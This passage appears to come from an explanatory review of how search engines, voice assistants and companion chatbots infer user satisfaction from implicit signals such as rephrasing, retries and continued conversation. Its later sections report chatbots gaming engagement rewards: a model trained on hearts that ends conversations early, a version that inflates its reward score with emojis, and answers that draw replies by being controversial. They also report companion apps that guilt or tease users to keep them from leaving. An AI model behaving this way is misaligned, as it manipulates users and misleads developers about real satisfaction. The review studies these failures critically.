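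That is less impressive than it sounds, because people were satisfied with about 87% of the tasks, so a model that always predicted satisfaction would have been right that often. A simpler model, which combined many of the same signals without judging each step, was right only 86.1% of the time. A better test is whether a model can find the unsatisfying tasks. Wang and colleagues measure this with an F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of those tasks and raises few false alarms. Their model scored 0.584 out of 1. A model that always predicted satisfaction would score 0, so the signals do help, but a company that used them to pick out unsatisfying tasks would still make many mistakes.

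Training on labels from outside observers can make a model worse at detecting dissatisfaction. On a second set of tasks, Wang and colleagues trained a version of their model on editors' judgements of each query and click. Its overall accuracy rose slightly, from 88.2% to 89.9%, but its score for detecting unsatisfying tasks fell from 0.469 to 0.352. The editors marked a page as good if it contained the correct answer. But some searchers were satisfied with pages that didn't contain it, and others opened pages that did and were still dissatisfied, perhaps because they overlooked the relevant passage.

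Combined signals can also help a company judge a change to its product, where it needs only an average over many users. Arkhipova and colleagues tested several measures in eight live experiments on Yandex, after experts had decided whether each change was an improvement. Time to first click agreed with the experts in one experiment, disagreed in two, and showed no significant difference in the other five. The team's own measure, which estimates from the whole session how likely the user is to switch to another search engine, agreed with the experts in five experiments and disagreed in none. Its most useful inputs were the wording of the queries and the number of sessions that day. Leaving out the times between actions made almost no difference in an earlier version of the model that used every available signal.

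## When do repeated queries mean struggle, and when exploration?

Kim and colleagues treated every click followed by a reworded query as a disappointment. Often it is one, but people also enter query after query to learn more about a subject that interests them. Hassan, White and colleagues (2014), in *Struggling or Exploring?*, tried to separate the two cases in Bing's logs.

In one example, a person with a question about H&R Block, a brand of American tax software, entered "can you use h & r block software for more than one year" and three related queries, including one about whether people have to buy new tax software every year. In another, a person started with "career development advice", moved on to articles about employment issues and to professional career advice, and also asked "what is a resume". Both sessions contain four queries and five clicks.

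Hassan and colleagues consider the tax session a struggle because its queries are very similar and some follow each other quickly, which suggests impatience. They define exploration as open-ended searching to learn about several sides of a topic, and they consider the career session exploration because its queries cover different sides. Speed alone would not distinguish the two sessions, since each person entered two queries within a minute. Struggle, as before, includes searches that eventually succeed.

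### Sorting 3,000 long sessions

Hassan and colleagues took four weeks of English-language Bing searches made in the United States in March 2013. They removed repeated queries and the 250 most common searches for a known website, such as Facebook. They then split each session into stretches on a single topic, keeping consecutive queries together if they were no more than ten minutes apart and shared a meaningful word, a top-ten result or a website among the top ten. They kept only stretches with at least three different queries, because one or two queries are too little evidence of either struggle or exploration, and drew 3,000 of these stretches at random.

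Crowdsourced judges looked at the queries, clicks and times in each session, and could open the pages the searcher had seen. They labelled 40% of the sessions as exploring, 36% as struggling and 23% as exploring with struggle (the searcher had trouble with some part of a wider topic). They could not classify the remaining 1%. If the judges were right, a team that counted every long session as a struggle would be wrong about 40% of them, while counting them all as happy exploration would overlook some difficulty in 59%.

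The judges also rated whether the searchers found what they needed. They rated more than 75% of the exploring sessions as successful. Of the struggling sessions, they rated fewer than half as successful, only a little over 15% as complete failures, and the rest as partly successful.

### What changes from one query to the next

The number of queries did not help to separate the groups. Exploring sessions had 4.50 different queries on average and struggling sessions 4.36, a difference that could be chance. The wording of the queries was more useful. Hassan and colleagues compared each query with the first one in the session, after removing common words such as "the":

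similarity = shared words / (words in first query + words in later query − shared words)

"Career development advice" and "professional career advice" share two words, so their similarity is 2 / (3 + 3 − 2) = 0.5. "What is a resume" shares none, so its similarity is 0. By this formula, the similarity of the later queries averages about 0.4 in the tax session and less than 0.2 in the career session. The researchers' version also counts misspellings, other forms of the same word and words with related meanings as matches.

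In struggling sessions, people stayed close to their first query, as if looking for the right way to ask the same question, while in exploring sessions they moved further from it, adding and removing more words. People who were exploring also clicked on more results per query, though this difference was significant only from the fourth query onwards, and they generally spent longer on the pages they opened. In struggling sessions, much of the reading time came after the last query, probably because many people finally found their answer there. Searches about software and downloads were more often struggles, and searches for clothes or travel guides were more often exploration.

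Varied queries can be a sign of difficulty or of exploration, depending on the comparison. This is why the finding about wording seems to conflict with *How does search behavior change as search becomes more difficult?*, the Google experiments in which people used more varied queries on hard tasks than on easy ones. Easy tasks presumably take fewer queries. Hassan and colleagues compared struggling people with exploring people, whose queries vary even more.

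### How well software can separate the two

Hassan and colleagues trained a classifier on these differences, with exploring and exploring with struggle combined into one class. They tested how its accuracy improved as it received more of the session:

| Information available | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always predict exploring) | 64% |
| First query only, with its topic and other people's behaviour after it | 73.6% |
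| The same, plus the searcher's behaviour on the first query | 74.2% |
| Behaviour on the first two queries | 75.7% |
| Behaviour on the first three queries | 80.4% |
| Whole session | 81.7% |

The searcher's behavior after the first query added almost nothing. Similarly, *Frowns, Sighs, and Advanced Queries* (Aula, Khan and Guan, 2010) reports that in Google's laboratory, people's first couple of searches looked much the same whether the task was easy or hard. People started to sigh, bite their nails, type full questions or stare at the results page only after some failures. The team's larger experiment linked struggle to advanced search operators, long stays on results pages, queries phrased as questions, and a longest query that comes in the middle of the session. None of these signs was reliable enough alone.

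An accuracy of 81.7% still leaves many false alarms. The classifier's F1 score, a measure Wang and colleagues also used, was 0.84 for exploring sessions and 0.79 for struggling ones. Since 36% of the sessions were struggles, these scores imply that the classifier found nearly all of them, but that about a third of the sessions it flagged as struggles were actually in the exploring class. Some of those false alarms would have been harmless, because the exploring sessions included people who had real difficulty with part of their topic.

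The researchers then added the classifier's prediction to an existing model that predicts search success from the order of queries and clicks. The model's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 74.1%, and to 76.8% when they used the judges' own labels instead of the prediction. Knowing why someone keeps searching seems to help, but the same judges decided both whether a session was a struggle and whether it succeeded. A judge who had just labelled a session a struggle may have been more inclined to label it a failure, in which case the higher accuracy could partly reflect that bias.

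### Struggles that end well

In *Struggling and Success in Web Search*, Odijk, White and colleagues (2015) studied what happens after people start to struggle with a search. They used a simple rule instead of a classifier to find nearly 7.5 million struggling tasks in one week of Bing logs from June 2014. They counted a task as a struggle if it had at least three queries on one topic and the first two led to no clicks, or only to visits of less than ten seconds. They counted the task as a success if the person clicked on a result of the last query and then did nothing more on Bing for at least 30 seconds, and as a failure if the last query led to no click or only to visits of less than ten seconds. They left out tasks that fit neither definition.

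By this rule, about 40% of the struggling tasks succeeded, so a developer who treated every struggle as a failure would mislabel them. The success rate ranged from 27% for the arts to 47% for computing.

The 40% is rough, because the 30-second rule is unreliable and a person who reads the answer on the results page has no reason to click. Odijk and colleagues checked the rule by showing judges 175 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair began with the same query, but the rule had counted one as a success and the other as a failure. At least two of the three judges agreed on 142 pairs. In 68% of these, they thought the supposed success had gone better, but in 25% they preferred the supposed failure.

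In one of the successful tasks, someone wanted to watch the US Open golf tournament in June 2014. They searched for "us open", "us open golf", and then "us open golf 2013 live", which had the wrong year. Their fourth query, "watch us open live streaming", led to a page that seemed to have what they wanted. Odijk and colleagues call this the pivotal query, when a searcher stops struggling and starts to make progress. In 62% of the tasks where judges agreed on the pivotal query, it was the last one, so a search engine often has little warning that a struggle is about to end. Even with the whole task available, the researchers' software picked the right query only 63.5% of the time, hardly better than always choosing the last.

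People also reworded their queries differently in successful and failed tasks. In successful tasks, 39% of the changes added a word, compared with 30% in failed ones. In failed tasks, people more often replaced a word, corrected their spelling, returned to an earlier query or started over. Odijk and colleagues think these people had trouble finding the right vocabulary.

The pattern is clear across millions of tasks, but it is weak evidence about any single task. An added word is 1.3 times as common in successes as in failures (39 / 30), so seeing one would raise the estimated chance of success only from 40% to about 46%.

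### Predicting frustration from logs and sensors

A struggling person need not be annoyed. In the experiment by Feild and colleagues, the 30 participants rated their frustration after every search and their success at the end of each task:

| Participant's rating of the task | Some frustration | No frustration |
|---|---|---|
| Highly successful | 46 | 85 |
| Less successful | 72 | 8 |

Of the 93 tasks without frustration, 85 (91%) were highly successful. Of the 118 tasks with some frustration, 72 (61%) were less successful. The absence of frustration was therefore a more reliable sign of high success than frustration was of lower success.

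Feild and colleagues then tried to predict the frustration ratings from a detailed record of each person's actions in the browser and from physical sensors. The sensors were a camera whose software estimated mental states from the face, a mouse that measured grip, and a chair that detected changes in posture. They trained their models on data from 20 people and tested them on the other 10.

The browser record predicted frustration much better than the sensors did, although the researchers had expected the opposite. They measured performance by mean average precision, which reaches 1 if a model ranks all of a person's frustrated searches above all the others. The best model scored 0.87 using five features: the length of the latest query, the average length of its words, the time spent on the task, the number of actions and the number of pages the person usually visited per task. The best model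 using only sensors scored 0.66. Feild and colleagues suggest that people may have kept their composure because others were working in the same room.

The winning model classified about 75% of searches correctly, compared with about 55% for always predicting no frustration. But it has limits as a way to separate struggle from exploration. It needs records of what people do after they leave the search engine, which usually means installing software on their computers. Also, all the tasks involved finding specific facts, such as a company's helpline number or the hours of a pet shop. Spending a long time on such a task is a bad sign, but someone planning a holiday may enjoy spending an hour on it.

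Edwards (2015), in *Engaged or Frustrated?*, studied both enjoyment and frustration in one experiment. Forty people ranked eight topics by interest, then searched for information on their two favourites and two least favourites. On some tasks, Edwards gave them poor results to frustrate them. Participants reported in questionnaires how absorbed, frustrated and stressed they felt.

People clicked and scrolled more both when they were absorbed and when they were frustrated, so a team that saw only the extra activity could not tell which had caused it. Clicks and scrolls were still the best behavioural predictors of frustration. The time between queries varied with interest and might help identify absorbed people. Unlike Feild and colleagues, Edwards found that physical signals improved her predictions. She measured heart rate and skin conductance, which people can't control as easily as their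 faces or posture.

### Do judges recognise struggle?

Feild and Edwards asked the searchers themselves, while Hassan and Odijk had outsiders infer struggle from the same log that the software would later use. The outsiders' labels may be careful, but they are not independent evidence of how the searcher felt.

The outside judges also often disagreed with each other. In the study by Hassan and colleagues, their agreement on struggling versus exploring was 0.59, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On a similar scale, Odijk's judges reached only 0.33 when rating searchers' success, though they used four grades instead of two. Hassan and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier may have learned what mattered to the judges rather than what the searchers experienced. Wang and colleagues had found signs of this problem when their model got worse at detecting dissatisfaction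 after training on editors' labels.

Newer work at Pinterest, a site where people search for and save images, has made struggle detection more accurate but has not solved this problem. *Improving searcher struggle detection via the reversal theory* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that effort means different things in different moods. One person looked through more than 900 results for "guy proposing ideas", bookmarked 27 of them and said in a survey that they had enjoyed it. Another entered more than 20 queries about curly hair dye and found nothing satisfactory.

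Reversal theory, a theory of motivation from psychology, holds that people switch between a serious state, in which they want to reach a goal, and a playful one, in which they enjoy the activity itself. The same effort can be stressful in the serious state and exciting in the playful one. Luo and colleagues therefore had annotators mark each of Pinterest's 24 topics as serious (health, jobs and finance, for example) or playful (entertainment, art and beauty). They assigned each session to a topic according to the links that the person had clicked, then adjusted the measures of effort in playful sessions:

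adjusted effort = serious average + (serious SD / playful SD) × (effort − playful average)

In an invented example, serious sessions average 4 queries with a standard deviation (SD) of 2, and playful sessions average 10 with an SD of 5. A playful session with 15 queries is one SD above the playful average, so the formula converts its count to 6, which is one SD above the serious average. Fifteen queries about party decorations would then count as moderate effort rather than extreme difficulty.

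The adjustment improved every classifier the team tried. On desktop sessions, it raised the accuracy of Hassan and colleagues' method from 84.2% to 89.8%, and the share of its struggle predictions that were correct from 76% to 85%. The best classifier reached 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71% for always predicting no struggle.

These figures again measure agreement with outside assessors, and the assessors' instructions make them less impressive. The training material described people who are researching a topic as not struggling, and people who try several versions of a query, or open different pages and then search again, as probably struggling. The classifiers received counts of exactly these actions, so part of their accuracy may come from reconstructing the instructions. In one of the examples given to assessors, the label was explicitly based on a "gut feeling".

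Two assessors agreed 73.3% of the time before a third settled their disputes. About 28% of the test sessions were ultimately labelled as struggling, and two people assigning that label at random at the same rate would have agreed about 60% of the time. If a classifier matches the settled labels far more often than the two assessors matched each other, it has probably learned the assessors' conventions well. We would need to ask the searchers to establish whether it has also learned to recognise struggle.

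Sorting by topic can also hide struggle. The person looking for hair dye would presumably fall under beauty, a playful topic, so the formula would count less of the effort that showed they were struggling. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess about someone's state can make detection worse, and that the theory may fit some people and cultures better than others.

### When a voice assistant treats rephrasing as a correction

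Someone who rephrases a request to a voice assistant is often correcting an error, such as a misheard word or the wrong song. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (2019) describes a method Amazon uses to apply these corrections in Alexa. If people who fail with one wording tend to succeed with another, Alexa can replace the first wording with the second before acting on the request, so the user doesn't have to repeat it and may never notice the change.

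The method models requests as a Markov chain. Each wording that people use has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next wording, or to one of two absorbing states, success or failure, where the chain ends. Amazon uses implicit and explicit feedback to decide which state a conversation has reached.

Suppose that 100 people say "play the river song". Twenty get what they want, 30 give up and 50 try again with "play Moon River", which succeeds 90% of the time. The routes to success are then:

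- success with the original wording: 20%
- success after rephrasing: 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%

"Play Moon River" is a good candidate to replace the original because more people succeed with it. A chain can also combine evidence from people who never used the same pair of wordings. If some people switch from wording A to B and others from B to C, the model can infer that C may be a good replacement for A.

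A replacement that helps most people can also break a request that worked for the rest. In this example, the 20 people who were happy with the original wording may have wanted a different song about a river, and they would now get "Moon River".

A system can also mistake a new request for a correction of the previous one. Many people coming home in the evening might say "turn on the hall light" and, a few seconds later, "turn on the kitchen light". Like a common correction, these requests are similar, close together and in the same order in many homes. If the system correctly records the first request as a success, the chain ends there and no harm is done. If it takes the second request as a sign that the first failed, it may learn to turn on the kitchen light when people ask for the hall light. Pooling data from many users removes individual oddities, but it would strengthen this error because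 the habit is widespread.

Once the assistant starts replacing requests, its own actions affect the evidence it learns from. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022), a later paper from the Alexa team, examines this problem. After a replacement, the user is reacting to the new request. If the system attributes that reaction to the original wording, it can keep bad replacements and reject good ones, and its performance declines over time. The team's solution tracks this dependence in the chain and judges each replacement by its own results. The improved version reduced defects by up to 31.22% in relative terms and adapted faster when many customers' preferences changed.

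## What happens when a chatbot is rewarded for keeping people talking?

When Alexa plays the wrong song, it has clearly failed. Success is harder to define for a companion chatbot, which plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character, because people come for the conversation itself, so developers have often treated more conversation as a sign of success. That is more reasonable than in web search, where bad results once led people to enter more queries on Bing. But people also keep typing to argue with a chatbot, to correct it or to say goodbye politely.

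### Three labels for the same answer

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, tested this idea on Chai, a companion app with millions of daily users. They labelled an answer as good if the user continued the conversation, if the user did not press the retry button, or only if both were true. The table applies the three rules to some invented cases:

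| What the user did after the answer | Continued | Not retried | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote back happily | Good | Good | Good |
| Wrote back to complain | Good | Good | Good |
| Asked for another version, then wrote back | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Left | Bad | Good | Bad |

None of the rules detects the complaint. The simplest continuation rule accepts any further message from the user. The team also tried stricter versions, such as requiring at least two more messages.

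The team trained small reward models on these labels. The chatbot was a six-billion-parameter model that the team had fine-tuned on novels. It generated four candidate answers to each message, and the user saw only the one the reward model scored highest. The chatbot itself did not change, so the experiment tested how well each rule helped choose among its answers.

For 30 days, separate groups of new users chatted with a version that used one of the three rules or with one that had no reward model. The table shows changes relative to the group with no reward model. Length is the average number of user messages per session, and retention is for day 30.

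| Rule | Length | Retries | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| Not retried | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users came back on day 30 without a reward model, the continuation rule would raise that to about 11.2% and the combined rule to about 13%.

The continuation rule produced by far the longest conversations but increased retention the least. The no-retry rule barely lengthened conversations, yet it increased retention twice as much. If people come back because they value the app, then conversation length is a poor measure of how much they value it.

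The team's usual tests would have favoured the wrong rule. They typically lasted twelve hours and measured only conversation length, which the continuation rule increased by 50.9% and the no-retry rule by 20.6%. A reward model normally went on to a retention test only if it set a new record for length, so the no-retry rule would not have qualified. Length also depends on factors unrelated to what the chatbot writes. When the team delayed every answer by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

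It is unclear why retention differed so much between the rules. Retries fell by about 8% under all three, so they can't explain the difference. A clue comes from Chai's star ratings. Users gave the top mark, four stars, to 84.3% of the answers they rated. Choosing answers likely to get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while choosing answers likely to get four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. Irvine and colleagues infer that avoiding bad answers matters more than finding the best ones. The no-retry rule may work for the same reason.

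The retention figures are not precise enough to settle the ranking. If each margin is one standard error and the results are independent, the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is about two standard errors, which is only suggestive, and the gap between 24.7% and 30.3% could easily be chance. The preprint is also unfinished. It gives one improvement as "X%", refers to a "section X", prints the same table twice and still contains a note about adding a hypothesis. It covers a single entertainment app with a chatbot that is very weak by the standards of 2026. The results may not apply to other uses, since someone with a tax question may be happiest when one message answers it and they have no reason to return.

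### Is a retry a complaint?

The no-retry rule assumes that people press the retry button because they dislike the answer. MiniMax, the company behind the role-play app Talkie, disputes this in *A Deep Dive into the MiniMax-M2-her* (2026). It reports that Talkie's users press the button mostly at turning points in a story, such as a confession of love, because they want their own "perfect moment". On this view, a retry can mean that the user cares about the scene. MiniMax gives no figures, and the two explanations are hard to separate, since someone who wants a perfect confession may also have disliked the first one.

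The Chai results suggest that retries are at least partly complaints. If people retried only for variety, it is unclear why choosing answers they were unlikely to retry would bring them back a month later.

Both accounts can be true, because Chai's reward model only had to compare answers to the same message. Suppose users retry 5% of answers in ordinary scenes and 20% in love scenes. A developer who compares the two kinds of scene will wrongly conclude that the chatbot is bad at love scenes. But if the four candidate answers belong to the same love scene, the higher rate affects them all, and the reward model can still pick the one people are least likely to reject. Clicks on search results are likewise more useful for comparing results than for judging a result on its own.

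A missing retry is also ambiguous. A user who gives up and closes the app doesn't press the button, so the no-retry rule counts the answer that drove them away as good. The combined rule corrects this, but it also marks down the last answer in every conversation that ended happily.

Developers can learn more from what happens after the retry. For example, they could use ChatGPT's question about whether the new answer was better to tell a complaint from curiosity about an alternative. Without such a question, a log may still record which version the user continued from, but that is weaker evidence because many people will continue from whichever version is on their screen.

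### Answers chosen to get a reply

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) examined what kind of answers these labels favour. The study used 3.1 million messages that BlenderBot, Meta's public research chatbot, sent to users between August 2022 and January 2023, along with the users' replies.

The team tried several definitions of a good answer. The loosest counted any answer that got a reply. Others required a reply of at least 20 words, or one of at least five words that a separate program classed as positive or joyful. For each definition, they trained a classifier to predict from the conversation so far whether an answer would meet it. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate answers, and the classifier picked the one with the best score.

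Crowdworkers compared the chosen answers with BlenderBot's ordinary ones and judged which were more sensible, engaging and friendly. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons the chosen answer won minus the percentage it lost. GPT-3.5 checked whether the answers were controversial or unfriendly or asked for information, and its labels matched the researchers' over 90% of the time.

| Reply that the classifier tried to get | Win rate | Controversial | Unfriendly | Asks for information |
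|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| Any reply | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| Positive, at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| Joyful, at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

The simplest form of Chai's continuation rule is to choose answers that would get any reply. This did not improve the answers and seems to have made them more controversial. Choosing answers that would get a joyful reply did improve them, and it halved the share of controversial ones.

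The samples were small, at 200 answers for each measure of behaviour. The rise from 17% to 24.5% is an increase from 34 controversial answers to 49, and a gap that large would appear by chance about 6% of the time if the samples were independent. The evidence for the fall to 8.5% is stronger, and the difference between 24.5% and 8.5% is far too large to be chance. The win rate of −1 is based on only 100 comparisons, because the team collected a second hundred only for the more promising definitions.

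Pang and colleagues suggest that the controversial answers might provoke users into writing back. This is a guess, because only crowdworkers read the new answers and no users received them. The classifier may instead have learned that people who are already arguing tend to reply, and so favoured answers typical of an argument. Questions can also prompt replies, and almost half of the answers chosen as likely to get any reply asked for information, compared with a third of the ordinary answers.

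Rewarding joy also has risks. An answer can please a user by flattering them, and the joyful definition did not reduce the share of answers that GPT-3.5 judged insincere (22.5%, compared with 20% for ordinary BlenderBot). Pang and colleagues warn that a chatbot that avoids all controversy might be unable to discuss injustice or a user's bad day.

Length was sometimes a useful signal. Answers chosen to get at least 20 words in reply had the highest win rate, although users can also write long replies when they are angry. Writing 20 words takes more effort than writing "what?", so it may be a better sign of interest. The team also tried to predict how many more messages or words the user would send, but the classifiers were right less than 60% of the time and the team gave up on both. A single answer seems to have limited influence on how long the conversation continues.

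### How Meta uses these signals now

Meta has since applied similar methods to AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters, eight of which were released after the public launch in July 2024. The stated goal was to increase engagement, and seven of those eight versions did so in seven-day experiments. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and 19.4% in depth (how much people used them if they used them at all).

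But the team's main reward model learned from trained annotators, who compared answers by how engaging they were. The team also built models to predict what users would do, including whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes. It used two of these models, which predicted continuing and giving a thumbs-up, to help rank candidate answers. It decided, however, that they were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly adjusts its answers to raise a score.

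Nie and colleagues give several reasons. Users often save their thumbs-up for the final answer, even when an earlier clarifying question was useful, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups scores long answers above clarifying questions. Thumbs-ups are also common at the end of conversations, as are flattery and pleasantries. Some kinds of conversation get a higher proportion of positive signals than others, so a model can predict those signals by recognising, say, a romantic role-play, without judging the quality of the answer.

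Training too hard on annotators' preferences is also risky. Version 12 beat its predecessor in 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons on data from real users, while successful versions had usually won 50 to 65%. Yet breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. The model had also started using far more emojis. On Meta's internal data, version 12 won only 43.7% of the comparisons, which could have served as a warning. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a sign that the model has learned to raise its reward score instead of pleasing users.

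Meta judged even the successful versions by how much people used the characters, and its experiments did not measure whether people were satisfied. Seven days is also short, given that Song and colleagues needed almost two weeks to detect a fall in visits to a worse search engine.

Meta had a different problem when it rewarded its chatbot for getting hearts from users. As Han and colleagues increased the weight on their heart predictor, hearts rose by up to 28%, but the model's helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one case, it replied to a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting with them. People often give a heart as they leave, so the model had learned to imitate the end of a pleasant conversation. With a third of the weight, hearts rose by 9.7% and helpfulness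 fell by only 4%.

A chatbot trained on heart reactions may therefore try to end conversations too early, while one rewarded when users keep talking has an incentive to prevent conversations from ending at all.

### When users try to say goodbye

Some companion apps try to stop people from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a user on six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with a character and then said goodbye. Two people judged the character's replies to the goodbyes.

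Flourish, a wellness app, never pressured users to stay. On the other five apps, 37.4% of the replies did, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at a secret. The figure ranged from 59% on PolyBuzz and 57% on Talkie to 13.5% on Chai. The audit doesn't show what caused this behaviour. Companies may have trained or instructed their characters to keep users from leaving, but a language model could also have learned to play a needy lover from fiction. Chai's low figure is a reason for caution about blaming rewards for continued conversation, since its developers had openly experimented with them.

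De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by asking 1,161 adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. Participants then had to say goodbye, and the chatbot answered with one of six messages, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
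|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the friendly goodbye. The hint at one more thing worked best, drawing about 16 times as many messages as the friendly goodbye ("up to 14×" in the paper's own summary). The ratio is so high partly because people wrote almost nothing after a friendly goodbye. The hint kept people 82 seconds longer.

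Participants also rated how they felt right after the chatbot's reply, and De Freitas and colleagues used these ratings to estimate how much of the extra engagement each feeling could account for. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time. This pattern fits short bursts of protest. Guilt and enjoyment did not explain any of the extra engagement.

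The evidence about anger is weaker than the evidence that the replies kept people talking, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings, which people reported only after the conversation. The evidence against enjoyment as the explanation is stronger. It comes from a second experiment, in which 1,160 people took part, that compared the hint with a friendly goodbye. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while expected enjoyment of continuing stayed at about 57. Whether people had chatted for 5 or 15 minutes made no difference.

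What people wrote suggests another motive. The researchers read 250 conversations from the first experiment in which participants had replied to a manipulative message:

- 75.4% repeated that they wanted to leave
- 42.8% were polite, sometimes reassuring the chatbot
- 30.5% were curious
- 14.8% reacted negatively

A conversation could fall into several groups. Politeness was almost three times as common as open annoyance, and most of the "engagement" came from people who were still trying to leave.

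If any reply counts as a success, a reward model would learn from all 250 of these conversations that the manipulative message was a good answer. A stricter rule requiring two more messages would exclude someone who only repeated their goodbye, but the hint got 3.6 messages on average and would often pass. Measuring time doesn't solve the problem either, because all five manipulative replies increased both the number of turns and the length of the session in minutes. MiniMax considers minutes the better predictor of satisfaction, but doesn't explain how it measured satisfaction.

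The participants were paid, said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and had talked to the character for 15 minutes at most. Someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year might feel much guiltier about leaving, or might be so used to its pleas that they ignore them.

If people's own predictions are any guide, a company that tracks how many users quit its app would notice the crudest manipulative tactics but miss the most effective one. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with either a neutral reply or one of the same manipulative replies, then rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The average rating was 46 out of 100 for the neutral reply, 74 when the chatbot grabbed the user's arm, and 70 when it claimed to exist only for the user. The hint, which had kept people longest, averaged 43, not significantly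 different from neutral. People can misjudge what they would do, so actual quitting rates may differ from these ratings.

People who keep returning to a chatbot may not benefit from it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) measured people's use of companion chatbots and their well-being at two points in time. Those who used companions more intensively at the start tended to do so later, and this sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being. The pattern was the same for people who confided more in the chatbot or used it more for companionship. There was no significant direct link between use at the start and later well-being, and the indirect associations were weak, with p-values between 0.025 and 0.048. The researchers did not assign anyone to use a companion, so people may have used one more often because their lives were getting worse.

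## What does a user's next message say about the last answer?

Chai's continuation rule counted a complaint as a success because it recorded only whether the user had written back. Reading the message avoids this mistake when the user writes something as clear as "that's wrong" or "thank you". But most follow-up messages are less clear, and the people and programs that sort them often disagree.

### Five kinds of feedback

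Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for feedback that users give without being asked. One of them read the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M that went beyond a single exchange, and set aside those that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223 conversations, 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in all:

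| What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Points out an error and says how to fix it | "No. I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Points out an error without a correction | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Asks for something the answer should have included | "Was it like that?" | 24 |
| Praises or thanks the model | "Thank you!" | 9 |

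Some of the four kinds of negative message are more useful to a developer than others. A correction describes a better answer, while "that's incorrect" only rules out the last one. A rephrased request often looks like the start of a new conversation, so an observer can recognise it only by comparing it with the user's earlier request.

Many follow-ups contain no judgement of the last answer. If someone gets a recipe for lentil soup and then asks for a dessert, we don't learn whether they liked the soup recipe. Other follow-ups are harder to classify. One LMSYS user asked how the model worked, got a general description, and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Don-Yehiya and colleagues treated this as a new request. Their software classified it as a sign that the description had left something out, which they concede is possible.

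Users also ignore mistakes. In a sample of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, earlier researchers had marked 48 errors but found only 11 cases of feedback.

Praise made up only 9 of the 101 cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest this is because correcting a model can get the user a better answer, while thanking it gets them nothing. If so, complaints will outnumber compliments even for a good product, so a team can't use the ratio between them to measure how often its answers fail.

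### Feedback in longer conversations

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. Two of them independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 when they also had to distinguish between kinds of negative feedback.

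The share of messages with feedback was higher later in the conversation, and most of that feedback was negative:

| User's message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 58% | 88% |
| Third | 81% | 80% |
| Fourth | 76% | 90% |
| Fifth or later | 96% | 99% |

These shares are probably higher than those in ordinary use. The LMSYS conversations were ones in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, and only 17 of them reached a fourth message. Other results in the same paper also imply lower shares overall.

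People who get what they want early tend to leave, so the fifth message comes mostly from people with difficult requests or bad luck. A developer who compares early and late messages is comparing different groups of users, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that the model's answers get worse during a conversation.

### What software finds and misses

A million conversations are too many for people to read, so researchers use language models to find the feedback in them. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, definitions of the feedback categories and some worked examples. On full conversations, 61% of the messages it flagged as any kind of feedback did contain feedback (its precision), and it found 36% of the messages that contained feedback (its recall).

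Suppose 100 messages in a log contain feedback. At these rates, the software would find 36 of them and miss 64. It would also flag 23 messages that contain no feedback, so 23 of its 59 flags would be wrong. A developer who trained a model to avoid the flagged answers would often be acting on complaints that no user had made. Treating the unflagged answers as good would be no safer, because most of the real complaints are about them.

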